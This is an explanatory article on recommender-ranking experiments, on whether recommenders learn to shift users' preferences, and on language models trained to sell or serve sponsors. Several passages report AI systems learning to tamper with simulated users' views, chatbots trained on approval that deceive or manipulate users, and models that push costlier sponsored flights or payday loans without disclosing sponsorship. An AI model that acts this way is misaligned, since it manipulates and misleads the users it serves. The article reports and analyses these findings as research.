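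Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-point narrowing of the thermometer gap. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so a 1.5-point narrowing would undo about two and a half years of that rise. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

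Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, so one result that passes the usual 5% test is only modest evidence by itself. The result is more convincing because all five estimates are in the same direction and other experiments have found effects of similar size. In one, Levy persuaded people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, which narrowed the gap by about one point.

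The effect on use varied by platform. Participants spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, for a net decrease of 15 seconds a day. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the results could differ on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

The gain on X is surprising if X's own ranking was already getting as much time from users as it could. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying "we don't know why we see this particular pattern", and speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives came as a relief. Another possible explanation is that X's ranking, which scored posts partly by predicted replies, was never very good at maximising time.

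Diverse Approval, the ranker that most directly favours posts both parties might like, was the exception. It reduced time spent on X and made no significant difference on Facebook or Reddit. It relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value, so the result may not apply to a system that uses their actual ratings.

Participants overall reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Both put unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and the news may have been unpleasant to read. The ranker that favoured bridging posts and demoted hostile ones was the most promising of the five, because it reduced polarisation without making reported experiences significantly worse.

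### Users' answers as the target

There is less public evidence on ranking by survey answers, because platforms run most of these tests themselves. Facebook's experiments with posts that users called "bad for the world" are known only through leaks. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) described a more open project with Meta employees. The plan was to adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to their feedback over several months, which would test whether the benefits of asking people outlast their first impressions.

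Researchers have also tried rankings designed to give people a more accurate picture of one another. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders control the ranking. A feed with a more varied mix of extreme and moderate posts improved people's understanding of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, the researcher Jason Burton draws on another experiment to argue that feeds need not divide or mislead people. But he and his colleagues note that platforms may hesitate to adopt such rankings if doing so threatens their business.

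### A campaign to send people to bed

A change to the ranking can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing with clips of 28 celebrities telling people to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that people stayed up watching for longer.

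For about a week, the platform changed its ranking score for a random 10% of users:

score = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only to the sleep reminders between 1 and 5 a.m., and it ended once the user had received one. The campaign therefore boosted at most one video per person, on a platform where people typically receive about 400 a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared.

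Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders account for the whole effect, they raised late-night use by 93% among people who saw one because of the boost. That is a large effect for a clip that usually lasted less than 30 seconds.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about its users. Suppose the system predicts that someone would finish 20% of celebrity videos, and shows her only the kinds of video with a predicted rate of at least 30%. Even if she would finish half of the celebrity videos, the system gets no data to correct its prediction, because it doesn't show her any. If the bonus puts one in her feed and she watches it, the system may start to show her similar videos, and it can continue to do so after the bonus ends.

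Changes in the feed support this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while books' share fell by 2.4%. Kinds of video that often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity videos tended to gain most. Use of live streams, which the boost did not affect, stayed the same, so people had not simply become fonder of the app.

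However, the researchers could not observe the recommender learning, and some details fit that explanation less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games did. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. The reminders may also have worked partly as advertisements for the celebrities.

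The platform chose the users at random, so the increase in use is much more certain than its cause. What the shared recommender learned may also have affected the other 90% of users, in which case the comparison understates the increase. Under a launch metric based on engagement, the campaign would have counted as a success, even though its public purpose was to get people to sleep.

Rankings don't always adapt in this way. In the toxic-post experiment, the platforms kept sending as many toxic posts as before, and the extension kept hiding them. One possible reason is that hiding posts gives a recommender fewer reactions to learn from, while boosting an unfamiliar kind of post gives it new reactions.

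### What personalisation adds at Netflix

Another way to value a ranking is to estimate what would be lost if a simpler one replaced it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) does this for Netflix, using a statistical model of about two million US users based on 35 days of viewing in early 2025. The losses are simulated, because Netflix did not give anyone the simpler recommendations.

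The model gives each title a value u for each user. This depends on what the user has already watched, and it rises by a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. The chance that the user picks the title on a given day is

e^u ÷ (1 + the sum of e^u over all titles)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, which makes the bonus hard to measure. The researchers therefore relied on variation in the recommendations that users' known tastes did not explain, including the random choices Netflix makes to learn about its users.

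The model was checked against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually watched.

| Replacement for Netflix's current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
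|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a method of the kind Netflix used in 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the titles' shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing. Matrix factorisation predicts tastes from patterns in what people have watched. In the simulation, it achieves three-quarters of the current system's advantage over random recommendations, but it leads people to a narrower range of titles.

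Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that with random recommendations, people would watch 84% as often as they do now. They could still search for titles, and the row for continuing a programme would stay the same. But the researchers assume that people would trust the simpler recommendations as much as the current ones, so the real losses could be larger.

Much of the benefit comes from choosing the right person for each title. Suppose a recommendation triples the odds that someone will watch a film. It raises a 10% chance to 25%, a gain of 15 percentage points, but raises a 1% chance to only about 3%, a gain of two. In the Netflix model, this extra response among well-chosen users accounts for 42% of the difference in viewing between users who receive a recommendation and average users who don't. Another 51% comes from the chosen users already being more likely to watch, and 7% is the effect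 a recommendation would have on anybody.

Most of the researchers worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in it. They also decline to estimate how much the recommendations are worth to users, because people can watch more for several reasons. The estimates do show that a platform that gives up personalisation can lose engagement simply because people find less they want to watch.

### The costs and effects compared

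| Change | Users and length | Use and ads | Effect on people | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Consenting users, around the US election | Substantially less time | No detectable change in attitudes | – |
| Ranking turned off, X, 2023 | 3,759 for 7 weeks | No clear change | No change in political views | – |
| Ranking turned on, X, 2023 | 1,206 for 7 weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations | New follows also changed the chronological feed |
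| Toxic posts hidden, 2022 | 742 for 6 weeks | 9% less time on Facebook, fewer ads seen and clicked | Wrote less toxic posts | – |
| Hostile partisan posts moved down, X | 10 days | – | Thermometer gap 2.1 points smaller | – |
| Five prosocial rankers, 2024–25 | 9,386 for up to 6 months | 15 seconds less a day in total, but more time on X | Gap 1.5 points smaller, slightly worse experiences | Rankers still running at the final survey |
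| Sleep reminders, China, 2022 | 200,000 for about a week | Total use up 2.18%, late-night use up 14.75% | Sleep not measured | Late-night use still up 3.6% after 8 weeks |
| Simpler recommendations, Netflix, 2025 | Model of 2 million users | 4–16% less engagement | Value to users not estimated | Simulation only |

### Why some experiments change attitudes and others don't

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different attitudes. Feelings about political parties build up over many years, while opinions about a current investigation or war can change more quickly. On X, turning the ranking on affected opinions about current events but not feelings about parties.

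A null result can also hide a small effect. Gauthier and colleagues combined polarisation and party loyalty into one measure, and their figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations for the effect of turning the ranking on. The five prosocial rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The measures aren't identical, but the X experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

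A bigger change to the feed doesn't necessarily have a bigger effect on polarisation. A chronological feed alters far more than a ranker that moves a few hostile posts, yet it had no detectable effect. This may be because it changes several things at once. On Facebook, it brought more political and untrustworthy content but less incivility, and these changes may have cancelled each other out. Users also kept the accounts they already followed. When people left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment, they stopped seeing those accounts there too, and polarisation fell.

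This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's other experiments in 2020 made narrower changes, such as removing reshared posts or political ads or demoting like-minded sources, and also left attitudes unchanged. The successful rankers may have done better because they dealt directly with hostility or added news people would not otherwise have seen.

Longer experiments haven't produced larger effects so far. The ten-day experiment on X narrowed the thermometer gap by 2.1 points, and the six-month test of five rankers narrowed it by 1.5. The experiments used different rankers, so the smaller result doesn't show that effects fade, but there is no sign that they keep growing. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

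None of these experiments could show what would happen if everybody's feed changed. Stray and colleagues expect that this would reduce polarisation more than changing only some people's feeds, because people would share fewer hostile posts and professional creators would have less reason to write them. This is plausible because users in the 2022 experiment wrote posts that were less toxic, but nobody has tested it on a whole platform.

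The effect on engagement could also differ. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for all users at once. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rises in about a third of the simulated cases, apparently depending on the month. When only one platform hides toxic posts, its users can also switch to a competitor, as some did to Reddit. The platform might lose less of their time if its rivals hid them too.

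## Would such a system learn to change its users?

What a feed shows people can change them. On X, users who switched to the ranked feed became slightly more conservative on current affairs. Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019) about algorithms that maximise the probability that users click on the items presented. Showing people what they already like raises that probability, but Russell argues that changing what they like can raise it further: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

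Predictable users are valuable when the system can predict what they will click. Suppose one reader clicks half of all political articles, whatever their slant, and another clicks 90% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. For every ten articles shown, a system that knows this can get an average of five clicks from the first reader, and nine from the second by showing only left-wing articles. Someone who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable, but has no value to the system.

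### A side effect, an incentive or a strategy

Russell's claim could mean three things, and each needs different evidence. Changed tastes may be a side effect, as when someone who sees a lot of cookery videos starts to enjoy cooking. The system may have an incentive to change its users, meaning that it would score higher under its objective if it did. Or the system may have learned a strategy of choosing items for how they change people, and so show items it would not otherwise show.

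Suppose a feed has two items. Users click item N with probability 0.5, and seeing it doesn't change their tastes. They click item P with probability 0.4 the first time they see it and 0.8 the next time.

| Items shown | First click | Second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, then N | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| N, then P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| P, then N | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P, then P | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

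A short-sighted system, which maximises only the next click, shows N twice, while a long-horizon system, which maximises the sum, shows P twice. If engineers value a later click at a fraction γ of an immediate one, showing P twice still scores higher when 0.4 + 0.8γ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ, so γ must be above one third.

Russell's argument that a system has an incentive to change its users holds if the objective adds up clicks over time, but not if it covers only the next click. A system that maximises only the next click can still change tastes as a side effect. If users clicked P with probability 0.6 at first, it would show P immediately, and their tastes would still change. The example also doesn't establish whether the change is bad, since P could be jazz or a conspiracy theory.

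A longer horizon can also protect users, though no single horizon removes every incentive to influence them. Suppose a clickbait headline gets a click with probability 0.6 but makes people so distrustful that they click the next item with probability 0.2. A system that maximises only the first click would choose it over N, but one that maximises the sum of both clicks would not. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But it also proves, for a simple class of cases, that over a long enough horizon the best policy is to change a person if the changed person brings a higher average reward.

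### Simulations in which the strategy appears

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the training procedure can determine whether a system acts on an incentive. In its simplest example, a program plays a game against its own previous move. If the program cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that maximises only its current reward should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

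Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. A program that always cooperates averages zero points a round, while one that never does averages minus half a point. The selection therefore favoured cooperation, although each program's own training was still based only on the current round. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate.

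A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news feed, where seeing a topic made users more interested in it. Adding the selection step made the recommendations accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among systems with the same accuracy, selection caused extra change only in those that were right more than about 60% of the time.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple games but not in the news feed. They also found that setting a standard learning algorithm to value only the current reward did not reliably make it short-sighted. It still cooperated in three of five runs because it picked up a correlation between its successive moves.

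In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise rewards over a series of actions. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

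Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Drawing on research into polarisation, they assumed that posts from the opposing side would make partisans more likely to click on posts from their own. For left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, before switching to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users and did not try to polarise the centrist.

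The detour can gain more clicks than it loses. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked 40% of left-wing posts, and the simulation capped the rate at 75%. If the detour raised the rate to the cap, 15 left-wing posts would bring about 11 clicks instead of 6.

However, a crude alternative earned about as much by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their system nevertheless kept settling on tampering, though a sceptic could reply that tampering gained it very little. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can learn such a strategy, but the polarisation was an assumption, so real people may not respond as these users did.

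### Removing the reward for changing people

Before releasing a new recommender, platforms could try to estimate how it would change people's preferences (the induced preference shift). *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a model that learns from past recommendations and choices. It then compares the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would develop if the recommendations were random.

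Their revised objective is the sum of the engagement the system gets and the value of the same items under each baseline. The table shows the results for simulated users.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, revised objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

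The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things they would have seen no value in by their initial preferences. The revised objective corrected this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight, leaving the system below even the short-sighted one. Few advertising businesses would voluntarily accept that loss. The loss could be very different with real users, since the researchers designed the simulated ones so that changing them would increase engagement.

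*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the system no credit for gains it makes by changing the user. In the example with two items, the system would value the second showing of P at 0.4, as if the first had not changed the user's taste. P twice would then score 0.8, N twice would still score 1.0, and the system would choose N. The system could still respond if the user came to like P for some other reason, because it starts each decision from the user's actual preferences. A penalty for change, however, gives the system a reason to prevent people's tastes from changing.

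In a version of Krueger and colleagues' news feed, this objective slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But their interests still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because these users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing the system's incentive to change users doesn't stop it from changing them as a side effect. If the article that suits somebody best today also radicalises them, the system will still recommend it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which is difficult to prove.

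More recent theory gives users and creators a larger role. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) is about people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes. It identifies conditions under which they would prefer a system that adapts to limit how far their tastes drift, even though they would consume less content. In *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025) model users, creators and a platform. Although each reacts only to current conditions, together they behave like an algorithm minimising a single mathematical function, and changing the ranking strategy changes that function. The model describes attention moving between items rather than changes in anyone's tastes.

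### What platforms have deployed

De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning for recommendation was still largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. But some experiments have been very large. In November and December 2024, the Chinese video company Kuaishou ran one such system for 20% of its short-video feed's users. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the system raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021%.

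*RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video streaming platform. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a system that accounted for only the next step. The reinforcement learning system counted rewards only up to the end of a session, so its training did not directly reward changes to users that would increase viewing a month later.

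Optimising for longer horizons is difficult because the system receives little feedback, and late. If somebody returns to an app after three weeks, it is hard to say which of thousands of recommendations brought them back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes work at Pinterest, therefore uses signals from people's next few interactions as a proxy for whether they will stay.

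These gains don't show whether the system changed people's tastes or served their existing tastes better, because records of what people click look much the same in both cases. It is similarly hard to tell whether the Chinese sleep reminders increased late-night use by persuading people or, as Luo and colleagues think, mainly by giving the recommender information about their tastes.

A platform could separate the two by adapting Google's test for ads blindness, giving groups of users different recommenders for several months and then showing everyone the same randomly chosen items. Google's results are good evidence of a side effect, but they do not show that a recommender has learned to change people on purpose.

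### How A/B tests can extend the horizon

A company can create a long-horizon incentive without reinforcement learning. Suppose it tests two short-sighted versions of its feed. One estimates the click rates correctly and shows N. The other overestimates the chance of a first click on P and shows P. If each user sees two items during the test, the inaccurate version gets 1.2 clicks per user and the accurate one gets 1.0. The company launches the inaccurate version, and later versions build on it.

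The A/B test plays the same role here as the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The longer a test runs, the more any change in users' tastes can affect the result, so the long experiments that reveal the harm done by annoying ads can also favour a feed that gradually makes its users easier to please. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. People using the new version returned more often to posts they had saved, and the increase was larger over seven days than on the same day. Nothing suggests that the increase came from changing anyone's tastes, but a version that worked that way could have passed the same test.

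This pressure is probably much weaker in practice than in the simulations. The simulated selection step copied whole models repeatedly, whereas a company chooses between a limited number of candidates that differ in many other ways. It will select a version that changes users' tastes only if somebody happens to build one and the effect is large enough to show up in the results.

### The sceptics' case

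*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that responds to Russell, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences but expresses doubt that existing systems do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so the gains are likely to be small compared with random noise and with what a system gains from showing people things they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and they then watch many of its videos, they may already have wanted videos like that.

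The argument about noise is only partly convincing for a very large platform. If seeing an item raised the chance of a later click from 5% to 5.05%, a test would need about three million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and the largest platforms have enough users for such a test. But to tamper effectively, a system has to learn which items change which people, and that divides the data into much smaller groups.

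The objection based on the distinction between preferences and information is harder to answer. In the example, P might be a song that users had not heard before. A higher click rate the second time would then mean that they had discovered something they liked, and most people would want a recommender to look for such songs.

### Whose preferences should count?

Even perfect data on how a system changes people would not show whether it serves them well. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Seeing the first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. The total is positive from the third onwards. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, and afterwards he will be glad it did.

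The paper compares eight answers to the question of which preferences the system should satisfy.

| Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores what they wanted before, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Those they had at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
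| Those they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Those they have at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| Those that determine the next response only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set chosen as correct, such as those of a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose it |
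| Every set they could come to have, all of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Adding up a recommender's clicks over time amounts to the first answer, and training a language model on people's approval of its finished replies is closer to the second. In the example with two items, showing P twice scores 1.2 by users' preferences at each moment, 0.8 by their preferences at the start and 1.6 by their preferences at the end. Showing N twice scores 1.0 on all three measures.

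Using people's initial preferences has another drawback, which the paper illustrates with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no answer is right in every case. They note that people can help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose wishes count, and they hope AI systems can do the same.

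*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. Its rule caps how far people's expected preferences under the system may diverge from those expected under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. This would prevent a recommender from transforming somebody's politics in a month, but the designer still has to choose the baseline, the caps and a way to measure the distance between sets of preferences. A cap on distance alone would also treat a course that gives someone a love of mathematics the same as a series of videos that turns them into a conspiracy theorist.

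## What happens when a language model is trained to sell or carries ads?

A recommender chooses among existing posts and ads. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the text itself, so its objective can affect every sentence. A company can train such a model to write whatever wins customers. It can also, without changing the training, take money from advertisers whose products the model might mention in its answers.

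### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 personas, each of which commented on both versions and then chose one.

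El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to make that text more likely. If the model gives the winning text probability π, the loss is −ln π. The second method, text feedback, adds a loss for failing to predict the audience's comments, which can show which part of a pitch worked as well as which pitch won.

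Neither loss rewards accuracy, although El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the texts against the original descriptions and articles. In their headline results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

These percentages are calculated in different ways. The trained model's pitches were chosen over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above a tie. The increases in harm are relative increases from a low starting rate. The table shows some of the results.

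| Task and model | Training method | Choices won | Harm measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
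| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The headline sales figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3%, and text feedback produced the 14.0%. The test used one pitch for each of 1,024 products, so a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, which could easily be chance. Qwen's disinformation posts rose from about 17 to about 49, which is much less likely to be chance.

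Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. Training on popularity therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, but nothing in the objective prevents that from happening.

The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win a sale with no penalty. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could penalise such fabrications, for instance by returning the case or leaving a bad review. They got broadly similar results with an audience defined by age, income and other demographics, but GPT-4o-mini simulated that audience too, so the models may have learned which pitches GPT-4o-mini picks rather than which ones people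 would.

Meta trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text, on the click rates of past Facebook ads. In an A/B test, its ads drew more clicks than those from an earlier model trained to imitate well-written ads. These clicks came from real people rather than simulated buyers, but a click usually comes before the purchase, so it can't show whether the product matched the ad.

Training on users' approval has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on positive feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive those users to get it. When only a few users were susceptible, the chatbots could learn to treat them differently, so a test that averages over all users might miss the problem.

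### An assistant with a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models without retraining them. The models came from seven families and included those behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The researchers described the commission in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users don't normally see. There they also suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise those airlines.

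In a test of 23 language models, a user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

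In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but on average 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price.

One defence of the models is that they were following the operator's instructions, as a shop assistant might. Businesses need models that follow instructions, and few customers would be surprised if a bank's chatbot recommended the bank's own accounts. But customers know who employs a shop assistant, while someone asking a general-purpose chatbot may expect impartial advice.

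An operator can't rely on instructions to get impartial advice from a model. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Unlike an ad auction, the models responded little to the money at stake. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on other models and varied both the commission and the user's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20%, or from $13.50 to $270 on a $1,350 ticket, made little difference. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%. The model seems to have responded to the request to favour sponsors and to whether the user could afford the ticket. A model trained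 to maximise the company's revenue might well respond to the commission too.

### What a short request changes

Maier and colleagues tested ten open models, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message.

| Added request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
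| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the last request also includes an instruction to choose by price. That instruction was almost as effective without the table, and nobody tested the table without it. A table also can't include a cheap flight that the operator has withheld from the assistant.

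These rates depend on how researchers classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the share that recommended the sponsor was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier. The effect of the last request is more certain, because all three classifiers put the remaining share below 2%.

The results were worse for a harmful product. Wu and colleagues had users in financial trouble ask for advice, and told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, while every other model did so at least 60% of the time. In the repeat, the open models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

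Maier and colleagues counted these cases by searching for names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against such loans would also count as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that the resulting error was below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. The rate of promotion would still be very high if the error were 10%.

They did not test whether a user's request would help here. They argue that somebody in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, so safety training is the main protection. Claude's results suggest that such training can work, since the same model recommended a sponsored flight in more than a quarter of trials.

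### Ads in today's assistants

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that users could avoid them by paying for the Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer free messages a day. By 31 August, OpenAI reported that the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at their current rate.

OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, though the company uses the conversation to choose which ads to show. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to select ads for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Microsoft says signals from conversations make the ads in its Copilot assistant more relevant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has kept its assistant, Claude,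 free of ads.

The flight experiments show what the models would do if an operator gave them sponsorship instructions. They don't contradict OpenAI's statement, because the researchers wrote those instructions themselves. To test a live assistant, outsiders could ask the same shopping questions many times from accounts with and without ads, and compare the recommended products. This might reveal a bias that affected only the accounts with ads, but it would miss one that affected every account.

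Outsiders also can't see the metric a company uses to decide which versions of its assistant to launch. If the company keeps the versions that raise ad revenue, more conversations may gradually turn towards shopping, even if no advertiser influences any individual answer.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would be easier to check. The model first writes an answer without ads. The platform then inserts labelled, pre-screened ads between the paragraphs and leaves the answer unchanged. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they don't need to see anyone's conversation.

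This design prevents the model from inventing claims about a product in the ad. It may also reassure users, who seem wary of ads in chatbots. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people, of whom 65% found such ads unacceptable and 4% found them acceptable. Their most common concern was whether they could still trust the answers.

Blending ads into the answer may also make the assistant slightly less capable. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads while answering lowered their performance by about 2% on some benchmarks.

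### When an ad costs more than it earns

An assistant's owner can include an ad in an answer and earn money now, or leave it out in the hope that the user will stay and eventually subscribe. Zhang and colleagues show that the most profitable policy is to include an ad only if its immediate revenue exceeds the future value of an ad-free answer.

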